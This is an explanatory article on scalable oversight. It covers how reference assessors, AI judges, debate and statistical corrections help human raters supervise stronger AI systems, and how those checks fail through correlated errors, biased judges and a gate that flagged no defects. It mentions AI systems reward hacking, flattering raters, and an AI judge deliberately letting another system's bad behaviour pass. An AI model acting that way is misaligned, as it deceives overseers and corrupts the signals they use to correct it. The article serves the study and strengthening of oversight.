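# Scalable oversight: can a stronger assessor calibrate weaker human raters?

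## Raters who cannot fully judge the work, and ways to help them

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep human supervision of AI systems accurate when the systems are more capable than their supervisors. Most of this supervision is rating. A company that builds a chatbot pays raters to score, label or compare its outputs, then uses their ratings to train and test the next version. When raters can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, the company can bring in a reference assessor, which is an expert, a panel or an AI model whose judgement is used to check, train or assist the raters. Whether this helps depends on how the company uses the assessor's judgement and how often the assessor is wrong.

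The main ideas date from 2016 to 2018. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) for the idea of using AI to help people evaluate AI. Three proposals followed in 2018. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simple tasks help people evaluate harder ones.

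Google DeepMind, where Jain and most of his co-authors work, prefers the name "amplified oversight". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, explained that their work aims at good supervision of any single situation, while "scalable" can suggest supervision of a very large number of situations, which is the job of a monitoring system. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the aim as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training, and report that most of the team's effort goes into debate experiments it has not yet published.

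### From a rating to a training signal

Ratings usually reach a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its appeal, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain, is partly cost: people find it quicker and cheaper to judge an answer than to write a good one themselves. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. In the common version the reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and training fits those numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

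$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal $r$, raters split evenly between them; a lead of 2 points for A means about 88% of raters would choose A. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get a higher $r$. No rater reads most of these answers. The reward model scores them in the raters' place, based only on the raters' earlier choices, each of which carries at most one bit of information.

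Developers also use ratings to measure models. They may have two versions of a model answer the same prompts and count how often raters prefer each one, or have raters check a sample of sentences and report the share that is accurate. If the same kind of rater supplies both the training signal and the measurement, a fault that raters miss can become more common during training while the score goes up.

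RLHF relies on checking often being easier than producing. Shah and colleagues compare this to the complexity classes P and NP, problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can verify quickly, and add that some AI outputs may be too hard for a person even to verify. Their example is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against what the client wanted. A rater with a few minutes for each item falls back on shortcuts. Longer answers tend to contain more information, so a rater who is tired or out of their depth may be tempted to prefer them, and reward models have a documented bias towards length. Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own views, which rewards flattery. Hiring more raters does little about this if they all take the same shortcut. Reinforcement learning then pushes the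 model towards whatever the shortcut rewards. This leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to win approval by exploiting its judge's mistakes.

### Four uses of a reference assessor

Fact-checking shows what a reference assessor can do. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked people to judge whether each was accurate. In a made-up example from their paper, a user asks why some lakes are green. The answer attributes the color to an abundance of nutrients, particularly phosphorus and nitrogen, and continues, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater has to decide whether that sentence is true and can use the web to check.

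Rater calibration means bringing a rater's verdicts into line with a standard, and the assessor can set that standard. Three people trained in fact-checking marked each sentence, and the majority verdict became its "golden label". For the lake sentence that label is "Accurate". If a recruit from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, finds no good source and picks "Unsupported", the scoring treats that as "Inaccurate", so the rating doesn't match the label. In one arm of the study, raters earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and matched the labels 80% of the time. An employer could also use the labels to teach raters, by showing them the correct verdict and the reasons for it after each attempt.

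An assistant can also help earlier, before the rater has decided. Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as a fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims (here, presumably, one about phosphorus and one about nitrogen), searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives an overall verdict. The rater may see all of this or only part, such as the quotations without the verdict and its percentage, which leaves the rater to draw the conclusion. The risk is over-reliance, where raters follow the assistant when they would have done better alone. Jain and colleagues test for this by comparing raters who saw the assistant's output with unaided raters on the sentences the assistant gets wrong.

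The same fact-checker can also replace the raters on some sentences. Jain and colleagues run it 50 times on each sentence, discard the runs with faulty formatting (leaving about 33 on average) and take the most common verdict. The model's confidence is the share of remaining runs that agree with that verdict. In their main analyses, the model's verdict is used when confidence is above a threshold of 0.62, and people decide the rest. If 30 of 33 runs return "accurate" for the lake sentence, confidence is 0.91 and the verdict is used, but if only 20 do, confidence is 0.61 and the sentence goes to people. At this threshold, people judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences. This method, which they call hybridization, helps only if people outperform the model on the sentences they receive.

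Finally, the assessor can argue both sides. The rater weighs two write-ups from the fact-checker, one concluding that the lake sentence is accurate and the other that it is inaccurate, perhaps on the ground that nitrogen does little for algae in many lakes. The hope is that each write-up will reveal any errors in the other.

In each of these uses, the rater is dealing with an opinion rather than the ground truth, which is whether phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. The golden label is the conclusion of at least two out of three trained people, and the AI verdict is a model's most common output. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the golden labels by hand and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate. When two of the three people were wrong, a rater with the right answer lost the point.

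### Two kinds of calibration, two kinds of gap

"Calibration" in this literature can also mean confidence calibration, the match between how sure a judge claims to be and how often the judge is right. Of all the verdicts given with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ should be correct. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure has perfect confidence calibration but is a poor fact-checker. A well-trained rater who matches the golden label nine times in ten but always claims certainty is overconfident, despite being more accurate. Routing sentences by an AI's confidence requires the AI to be well calibrated in this sense, since a threshold is useless if the model is as sure of its mistakes as of its correct verdicts. Jain and colleagues found their model's confidence fairly well calibrated against the golden labels, and warn that many AI raters may lack this property.

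Raters can fall short of an assessor because they have less information (an information gap) or less skill (a capability gap). For the lake sentence, one good quotation might close the information gap. A rater with a capability gap can have the right page open and still not be able to tell whether it supports the claim. On Jain and colleagues' sentences, the AI agreed with the golden label 87.7% of the time and individual recruits 75.1%. Both could search the web, so skill, time or effort must account for a good part of the difference.

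The distinction between information gaps and capability gaps matters when interpreting experiments, because information gaps are much easier to create. The experimenter hides a text from the judge (whoever gives the final verdict, a person or a weaker model) and lets the AI quote from it. Shah and colleagues object that this leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas the gap between people and a superhuman AI would probably also involve reasoning and persuasiveness. Using a weaker language model as the judge does create a capability gap, but the model may reason too poorly to follow the arguments, and its failures may be nothing like a person's.

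### Critics, debaters and consultants

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer and reports them to the judge. For the contract of several thousand pages, a critic might point to a few lines, and the client could quickly say whether they defeat the purpose. The judge still has to decide whether the criticism is sound.

Debate adds a second AI system to challenge the first. The two argue for opposing answers, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and the judge decides between them. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Theorists have proved results about when this holds, but whether it holds with real debaters and judges has to be tested empirically.

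In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge, without an opponent. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half of the time. A judge who always agrees with such a consultant scores 50%, so debate can easily score higher if judges are credulous. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always agrees then scores as well as the system itself, and a strong system's score is hard to beat. Open consultancy is also closer to the ordinary case of a person reading an AI's answer, because a model told to defend a falsehood may do so clumsily, whereas a model that is simply mistaken answers as fluently as usual.

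### Sandwiching

If a system outperforms every expert, nobody can check the results of an experiment on supervising it. Recchia and colleagues credit Ajeya Cotra (2021) with a way around this problem called sandwiching, which Irving and Askell anticipated in 2019 and Bowman and colleagues tested in 2022. The experimenter picks a task at which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group works with the model, using the method being tested, such as a critic or a debate, and the more skilled group then checks the result. For instance, people who cannot program might judge a model's code with its help, and software engineers would then check their verdicts. If the non-experts' verdicts are close to the engineers', the method has made up for the skill the non-experts lack.

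Sandwiching makes the question testable today because it needs only a model that is stronger than some people, and many such models exist. But the experts must stay out of the procedure until the results are marked. If their labels train the model or shape its advice, the non-experts may do well because they received expert knowledge through the model, which could not happen with a system beyond all experts. Jain and colleagues' study is close to this design, with recruits as the non-experts, the AI fact-checker as the model and trained fact-checkers as the experts. However, trained raters wrote the demonstrations used to train the AI fact-checker, though they came from a different pool than the one that supplied the golden labels. That is a sensible way to build a useful tool, but it makes the study weaker evidence about systems that no human could have taught.

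Jain and colleagues expect golden labels from experts to become harder to collect as models improve. They suspect that for some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to get them.

### When the raters cannot check the assessor

People want AI help most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgement to know whether the help is any good. Recchia and colleagues call this a potential dependency trap. A rater who needs the fact-checker because they don't know lake chemistry will find its quotations plausible and agree, so if it has misread a source, the error goes into the data as a human verdict. Two well-documented tendencies make this worse. Automation bias is the habit of assuming that a machine's solution is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the wider habit of favouring whatever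 fits an existing belief, such as the belief that the system is usually right.

A second assessor helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Two models trained on similar data may have correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than chance would predict, and their agreement then gives the rater false reassurance. Shah and colleagues also consider an AI judge that deliberately lets another system's bad behaviour pass. They suggest testing the judge by slightly altering real outputs to contain a known failure, then checking whether it flags them. This test is useful but covers only faults that people know how to construct. Raters will approve an output whose fault neither they nor the testers would recognise, and the reward model will learn from it as it would from any good answer.

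## What a fallible reference does to the raters measured against it

The simplest way to check raters is to count how often their verdicts match the reference assessor's. If the reference is sometimes wrong, this count measures agreement with the reference rather than accuracy, and it can rank a careful rater below a lazy one.

Suppose every item has two possible verdicts, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate". A rater is right with probability $a$ and the reference with probability $r$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the rater is no more likely to slip on the items the reference gets wrong than on any others. The two match when both are right, which has probability $ar$. They also match when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)(1-r)$, because with two verdicts there is only one way to be wrong. The agreement rate is therefore

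$$A = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

If a reference is right 90% of the time, a flawless rater agrees with it on only 90% of items. A rater who is right 75% of the time scores 70% (0.675 + 0.025), with the last 2.5 points coming from mistakes that happen to match the reference's. A rater who copies the reference scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time.

An employer who pays raters by agreement with the reference, or who keeps those with the highest scores, therefore rewards copying the reference more than perfect work. Luck also matters more when raters are scored on few items. The bonus in Jain and colleagues' study required 80% agreement with the golden labels over at least six ratings, so a rater who stopped at six needed five matches. If those labels were right 90% of the time, a flawless rater who stopped at six would miss the bonus about one time in nine, while a rater who was right 75% of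 the time would get it about two times in five and a copier would always get it.

Raters can copy the reference only if they can see or guess its verdicts. An employer can hide the test items among ordinary ones, but a rater who knows which chatbot serves as the reference can ask it for its verdicts.

Copying the reference doesn't always make ratings worse. It raises the 75% rater's accuracy to 90%, which may satisfy someone who only wants accurate labels this week. But the rater no longer checks the reference. Out of 100 items, the reference gets 10 wrong. An independent 75% rater disagrees with it on an average of 30 items, including 7.5 of those 10, so a third person who reviews the disagreements would find most of the reference's mistakes. If the rater copies, there are no disagreements to review, and all 10 mistakes stay in the data. Copying also makes a rater who is better than the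 reference less accurate. Someone who is right 95% of the time would lose 5 points of accuracy to raise their agreement with the reference from 86% to 100%.

### Recovering accuracy from agreement

If the employer knows $r$ from some other source, solving the formula for $a$ gives the rater's accuracy:

$$a = \frac{A + r - 1}{2r - 1}$$

If a rater agrees 70% of the time with a reference that is 90% accurate, the rater's estimated accuracy is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Dividing by 0.8 also magnifies sampling error. Over 100 items, the 70% agreement rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which becomes 5.7 points for the accuracy estimate. With a reference that is right only 60% of the time, the divisor falls to 0.2 and the same rater's standard error grows to about 25 points, which makes the estimate useless.

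The formula gives the copier an impossible accuracy of 112.5%, which is a useful warning sign. In the long run, no independent rater can agree with a reference more often than the reference is right. So if a rater keeps scoring above 90%, either the rater shares the reference's mistakes or the reference is more accurate than the employer thinks.

Partial sharing sets off no alarm. Let $c$ be the share of items on which rater and reference are both wrong. They are then both right on a share $a + r - 1 + c$, and the agreement rate becomes

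$$A = a + r - 1 + 2c$$

If a rater is right on 75% of items and the reference on 90%, they agree on 65% of items plus twice $c$, where $c$ is the share of items both get wrong. Since $c$ can be anything from 0 to 10%, two equally accurate raters can differ by 20 points in their agreement with the reference, depending only on which items they get wrong. The table shows the cases for a reference that is right on 90 of 100 items.

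| Rater | Accuracy | Agreement with the reference | Reference mistakes exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 90% | 10 of 10 |
| Independent errors | 90% | 82% | 9 of 10 |
| Independent errors | 75% | 70% | 7.5 of 10 |
| Makes all the reference's mistakes and 15 more | 75% | 85% | 0 of 10 |
| Copies the reference | 90% | 100% | 0 of 10 |

The rater who makes all the reference's mistakes scores higher than an independent colleague who is 15 points more accurate. An employer who applies the inverted formula would estimate the first rater's accuracy at 94%, which is believable but 19 points too high.

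### Random errors and systematic errors

The single number $r$ doesn't show whether the reference's mistakes follow a pattern. An expert who clicks the wrong button one time in ten makes random errors, which mostly add noise. Raters who learn from this expert's feedback are occasionally misled, but they get more correct lessons than wrong ones on every kind of item. The same holds for a reward model. If 88% of raters prefer answer A, it has a 2-point lead. Flipping one choice in ten at random lowers that share to 80% and the lead to about 1.4. A still wins, and more data can make the estimate of this smaller lead as precise as needed.

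Now suppose the reference's mistakes all fall on one kind of item, such as sentences with a citation that doesn't support them, and the reference accepts every one. Raters who learn from it will conclude that a citation is enough, and the reward model will learn the same rule, which invites reward hacking. Here more data makes things worse, since each new verdict from the reference reinforces the wrong rule. Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to check the reference on each kind of item separately, against a source they trust more.

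When two assessors make the same error, it is usually because they have learned the same false rule, so both get the item wrong whenever the rule applies. If their errors were random, they would rarely make them on the same item.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model as the reference for another, and they may hope that a judge from a different company will make different mistakes. To test this, researchers need a measure of agreement that accounts for accuracy, because good models often agree just by being right. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed such a measure, called error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people. It takes the share of items on which two assessors are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected if their errors were independent, and divides the result by the largest possible excess.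 Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items, compared with 50% of items for two models with 50% accuracy. Without the subtraction, accurate models would therefore look alike even if their errors were unrelated.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, improved on this in two ways. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, two models can be wrong differently, which error consistency treats as agreement. It also ignores how sure the models are, so a model that puts 51% on an option and one that puts 49% on it can look like opposites. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives the chance that answers drawn from the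 two would match. The average over all questions is the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $K$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

With two options, the expression on the left is the agreement formula again. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. If two models both average 0.8 accuracy on four-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

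Goel and colleagues then tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They put 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects, to 39 models. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list, which gave the data for $\kappa_p$, and once in its own words. Nine judge models marked the free answers as right or wrong without seeing a solution. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

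Part of that correlation is legitimate, because better models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. They point out that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher marks. Proving that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

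One study sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes on both tests. Harder questions explained little of the trend. This is a problem for anyone who plans to rely more on AI references as models get better.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, against one third if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the figure was 42.3%, against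 12.7% for random picks. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reasonable guesser. But shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion just as much when they come from tempting options as when they come from a defect the models share.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. So choosing another supplier doesn't guarantee an employer an independent second opinion.

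Kim and colleagues also took the most accurate model from each provider on Helm and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. Models less accurate than this judge scored too high, especially those from the same provider, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Like the flawless rater, models more accurate than the judge scored too low because they lost points for being right where the reference was wrong.

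Both studies tested models that have since been surpassed, and newer models may share more mistakes or fewer. The studies also compared models only with each other, so they don't show how far people share an AI's mistakes. Raters who look things up with a chatbot, though, will pick up some of its errors.

### Correcting a judge with a small trusted sample

An employer who can afford some careful human labels can use them to find out how the reference errs. Consider an AI judge, a language model that marks other models' outputs as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of outputs is really correct, the judge passes a share

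$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

This is the agreement formula with separate error rates for correct and incorrect items. Rogan and Gladen turned it around in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that passes 90% of correct outputs (sensitivity 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (specificity 0.7). If it passes 60% of a model's outputs, the corrected estimate is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50% correct. The raw pass rate is too high when true accuracy is below 75%, because the judge passes many wrong outputs, and too low above 75%, because it rejects some correct ones. It also understates differences. When a model improves from 20% to 50% correct, its pass rate rises from 42% to 60%, an apparent gain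 of 18 points instead of 30.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the bias by subtraction. The judge marks everything, and people also label a random sample. If the judge passes 60% overall, and in the sample the judge passes 62% while people pass 52%, the judge is 10 points too generous and the estimate is 50%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the judge counts:

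$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that people pass, and the two $\hat p$ are the judge's pass rates overall and in the sample. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just $\bar Y$.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples. The table applies their formulas and Lee's to the same judge, assuming that half of the outputs are actually correct and that there are 200 human labels and a practically unlimited number of judge verdicts.

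| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average of the 200 human labels, no judge | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | ±5.5 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than averaging the human labels without a judge, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence of how many outputs in the sample were correct. PPI++ does best, but it improves on the human average only about as much as 120 more human labels would.

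In exchange, Rogan-Gladen can work even when the labeled sample isn't representative. Suppose the employer reuses a set of old labeled outputs, 80% of them correct. The judge would pass 78% of that set, so it looks 2 points too strict, and PPI would estimate the new model's accuracy at 62% when it is really 50%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stays at 50%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the old outputs as on the new ones.

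Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected judge works better than using the same human labels directly. With the Rogan-Gladen correction and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85%, and even then the judge helps only when true accuracy is near 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, and none qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on an easier benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

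Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made the comparison with newer models. Eight models answered MMLU-Pro questions and each judged the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only 6 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, it did so in no pairs. The calculation favours the judges by leaving out the labour of finding enough wrong answers to measure specificity. However, it uses a correction of the Rogan-Gladen type, and PPI++ might have saved labels in more pairs.

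Their data also show why a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, yet the correction would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 gets about 81% of these questions right, so a judge that passed every answer would be right about 81% of the time and provide no information.

### When the judge is barely better than chance

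The key quantity is the denominator in the Rogan-Gladen formula, $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, known as Youden's index. It equals the judge's pass rate on correct outputs minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. A perfect judge has $J = 1$, while a judge with $J = 0$ passes correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so its verdicts give no information about which outputs are correct.

Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the numerator. If a judge passes 90% of correct outputs and 80% of incorrect ones, $J$ is 0.1. When half the outputs are correct, the judge passes 85% overall, and the formula returns 50% if the error rates are exact. If a small sample puts specificity at 23% instead of 20%, the estimate rises to 62%, and if the sample puts it at 17%, the estimate falls to 29%. Errors of 3 points are common with 100 labelled examples. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge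 Estimation*, notes that the variance of the estimate grows as $1/J^2$, so a judge with half the $J$ needs about four times the data.

PPI++ does better because the best $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $J$, so the method relies more on the human labels as the judge gets worse, and only on them at $J = 0$. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested another way to limit the damage when there are very few human labels. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a plausible range taken from the labelled sample. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence.

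Fiedler is more worried about measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them in the Rogan-Gladen correction for every model the judge marks. He measured $J$ for Mistral Large as a judge of MMLU-Pro biology answers. It was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics questions the figures were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one case, correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In his simulations, when the judge's error rates differed enough between two models, the shared correction gave worse results than the raw marks.

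### A gate that flagged nothing

A judge can also miss so much that there is nothing to correct. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested an AI agent that their company, Lumivate, built to take food and drink orders. They ran simulated multi-turn conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, and an automated gate passed or failed each one. In one batch of 100 conversations the gate failed none, but a person who read the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

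The Rogan-Gladen formula turns an apparent defect rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less, whatever error rates one assumes for the gate. If the gate flagged 10% of conversations and were known to catch one defect in five with no false alarms, the formula would give a defect rate of 50%. With no flags, the employer can't tell whether the product has no defects or the gate misses them all. PPI still works here, but only because it returns the average of the human ratings, with no contribution from the gate.

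The silence was partly due to how the system was set up. A language model scored every conversation for understanding of the customer's intent, for tone (labelled "brand voice") and for personalization, and it could add a note about a suspected bug. But the gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model wrote bug notes on 125. Of these, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms an order, and the model filed 113 of them under brand voice because it had no category for such faults. The gate acted on none of the notes. The case is therefore weaker evidence about what AI judges can detect than the headline count suggests, but it does show that a company can collect correct observations and then fail to act on them.

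The misses were also systematic. Some of the faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, got through less often. The system did worst on faults that require comparing several turns, such as when a customer mentions a dairy allergy after putting dairy in the cart and then confirms the order. Raters who took their standards from this gate would learn that such faults don't count.

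The human count of 23 defects is uncertain because it rests on one analyst's reading. When two people independently labelled a different sample of 80 conversations, they agreed on 72, and in seven of the eight disagreements one of them had missed a real defect, which suggests that 23 is too low. But in another batch, a second reviewer who tried to refute each suspected problem upheld only 85 of 147, so a lone analyst may also report faults that aren't there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that difficult kinds of conversation are more common in their simulated set than they would be among real customers.

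### Estimating accuracy with no answer key

All these corrections need some labels that the employer trusts. For some work nobody can supply them, and then the only evidence is how assessors agree with each other. This is sometimes enough. For two verdicts and independent errors, the agreement formula can be rewritten as

$$2A_{xy} - 1 = (2x - 1)(2y - 1)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two assessors' accuracies. With three assessors there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. Suppose that X and Y agree on 70% of items, X and Z on 74%, and Y and Z on 65%. The left-hand sides are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. Multiplying the two that involve X and dividing by the third gives $(2x-1)^2 = 0.64$, so $x$ is 90%. In the same way $y$ is 75% and $z$ is 80%. (The equations also allow all three to be worse than chance, with accuracies of 10%, 25% and 20%, so one must assume that they aren't.)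 No one needed to know a single correct answer.

Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the true answer is a hidden category that they infer from the verdicts. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a general version that gives every assessor separate error rates for each kind of answer. Their method starts from something like the majority vote and estimates each assessor's error rates against it. It then recounts the votes, giving reliable assessors more weight, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that even two assessors can be enough if they judge two groups of items in which the true answers occur at different rates. Each group yields three independent counts, so there are six counts for six unknowns (a sensitivity and a specificity for each assessor, and the true rate in each group).

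These methods rely on errors being independent once the true answer is fixed, and AI models' errors often are not. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, while a person is right 75% of the time and errs independently. The models agree with each other on every item, and each agrees with the person on 65%. The equations then put the models' accuracy at 100% and the person's at 65%, because they count the models' shared mistakes as correct answers and the person's disagreements with them as errors. With only three assessors, the data can't reveal the problem, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates perfectly. A fourth assessor gives six agreement rates for four unknowns, so some violations would show up as a poor fit. But if most of the panel consists of similar models, the estimates will still follow the majority.

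### Experts who can only say "not in my field"

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from a different kind of partial knowledge. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but can still say that it isn't a heart disease. If each of the $K$ options on a question falls in a different specialist's field, the employer can pick a specialist at random for each question and ask only whether the answer lies in that field. A yes gives an ordinary label, while a no rules out one wrong option.

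These "no" answers are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy $a$. Let $q$ be the share of ruled-out options that the system avoided choosing. When the system is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and since the specialist was chosen at random, the chance that this is the one ruled out is $1/(K-1)$. So

$$q = a + (1-a)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

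With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A system that guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time, and the same formula gives the expected 25%.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes $1 + (K-2)/a$ ruled-out options. That is about 4 for the system in the example, but about 71 for a system with 20% accuracy on a 16-option test. Yin and colleagues had this problem with Japanese financial reports classified into 16 industries. They estimated the system's accuracy at 19% from ordinary labels and at 11% from ruled-out options alone, and the second estimate had a typical error of about 16 points. On medical abstracts, which have fewer categories and far more items, the two estimates were 70% and 69%. Combining both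 kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gave steadier results than either alone.

No specialists took part in these tests; the researchers generated the "no" answers from the benchmarks' answer keys, so every one was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, their fields overlap, and some will be too quick to send a hard case to someone else. The formula multiplies such errors by $K-1$. If specialists wrongly ruled out the true answer on 2% of the four-option questions, a system with 70% accuracy would appear to have about 66%.

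## What has been proved about debate before a limited judge

Yin and colleagues considered specialists who could each answer only a narrow question, but whose answers were enough to measure an AI system. In a debate, two AI systems with opposing goals choose the narrow question by searching a large problem for one small point that decides the whole answer. The judge rules only on that point. Since 2018, theorists have proved how large the problem can be. Their results depend on assumptions about the debaters, the problem and the judge, and they have relaxed the assumptions about the debaters much further than the ones about the judge.

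### A dispute about a sum

Suppose a judge needs the total of eight numbers, 3, 9, 4, 7, 2, 8, 5 and 1, but has time to look at only one of them. One debater, Alice, says the total is 40, when it is 39. The rules require her to split her claim into two smaller claims that add up to 40. The other debater, Bob, picks the one he disputes, and Alice splits that one in the same way.

| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
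|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight numbers total 40 | First four 23, last four 17 | Last four (really 16) |
| 2 | The last four total 17 | Fifth and sixth 10, seventh and eighth 7 | Seventh and eighth (really 6) |
| 3 | The seventh and eighth total 7 | Seventh 5, eighth 2 | Eighth (really 1) |

The judge looks at the eighth number, finds 1 instead of 2, and rules for Bob. Alice can put the error wherever she likes, but her parts have to add up to a false total, so in every round at least one part is false. If she had said 39, every part could have been true and Bob would have lost whichever he picked. The judge's work barely grows with the length of the list. For a list of 1,048,576 numbers, the judge checks one addition in each of 20 rounds and still looks at only one number.

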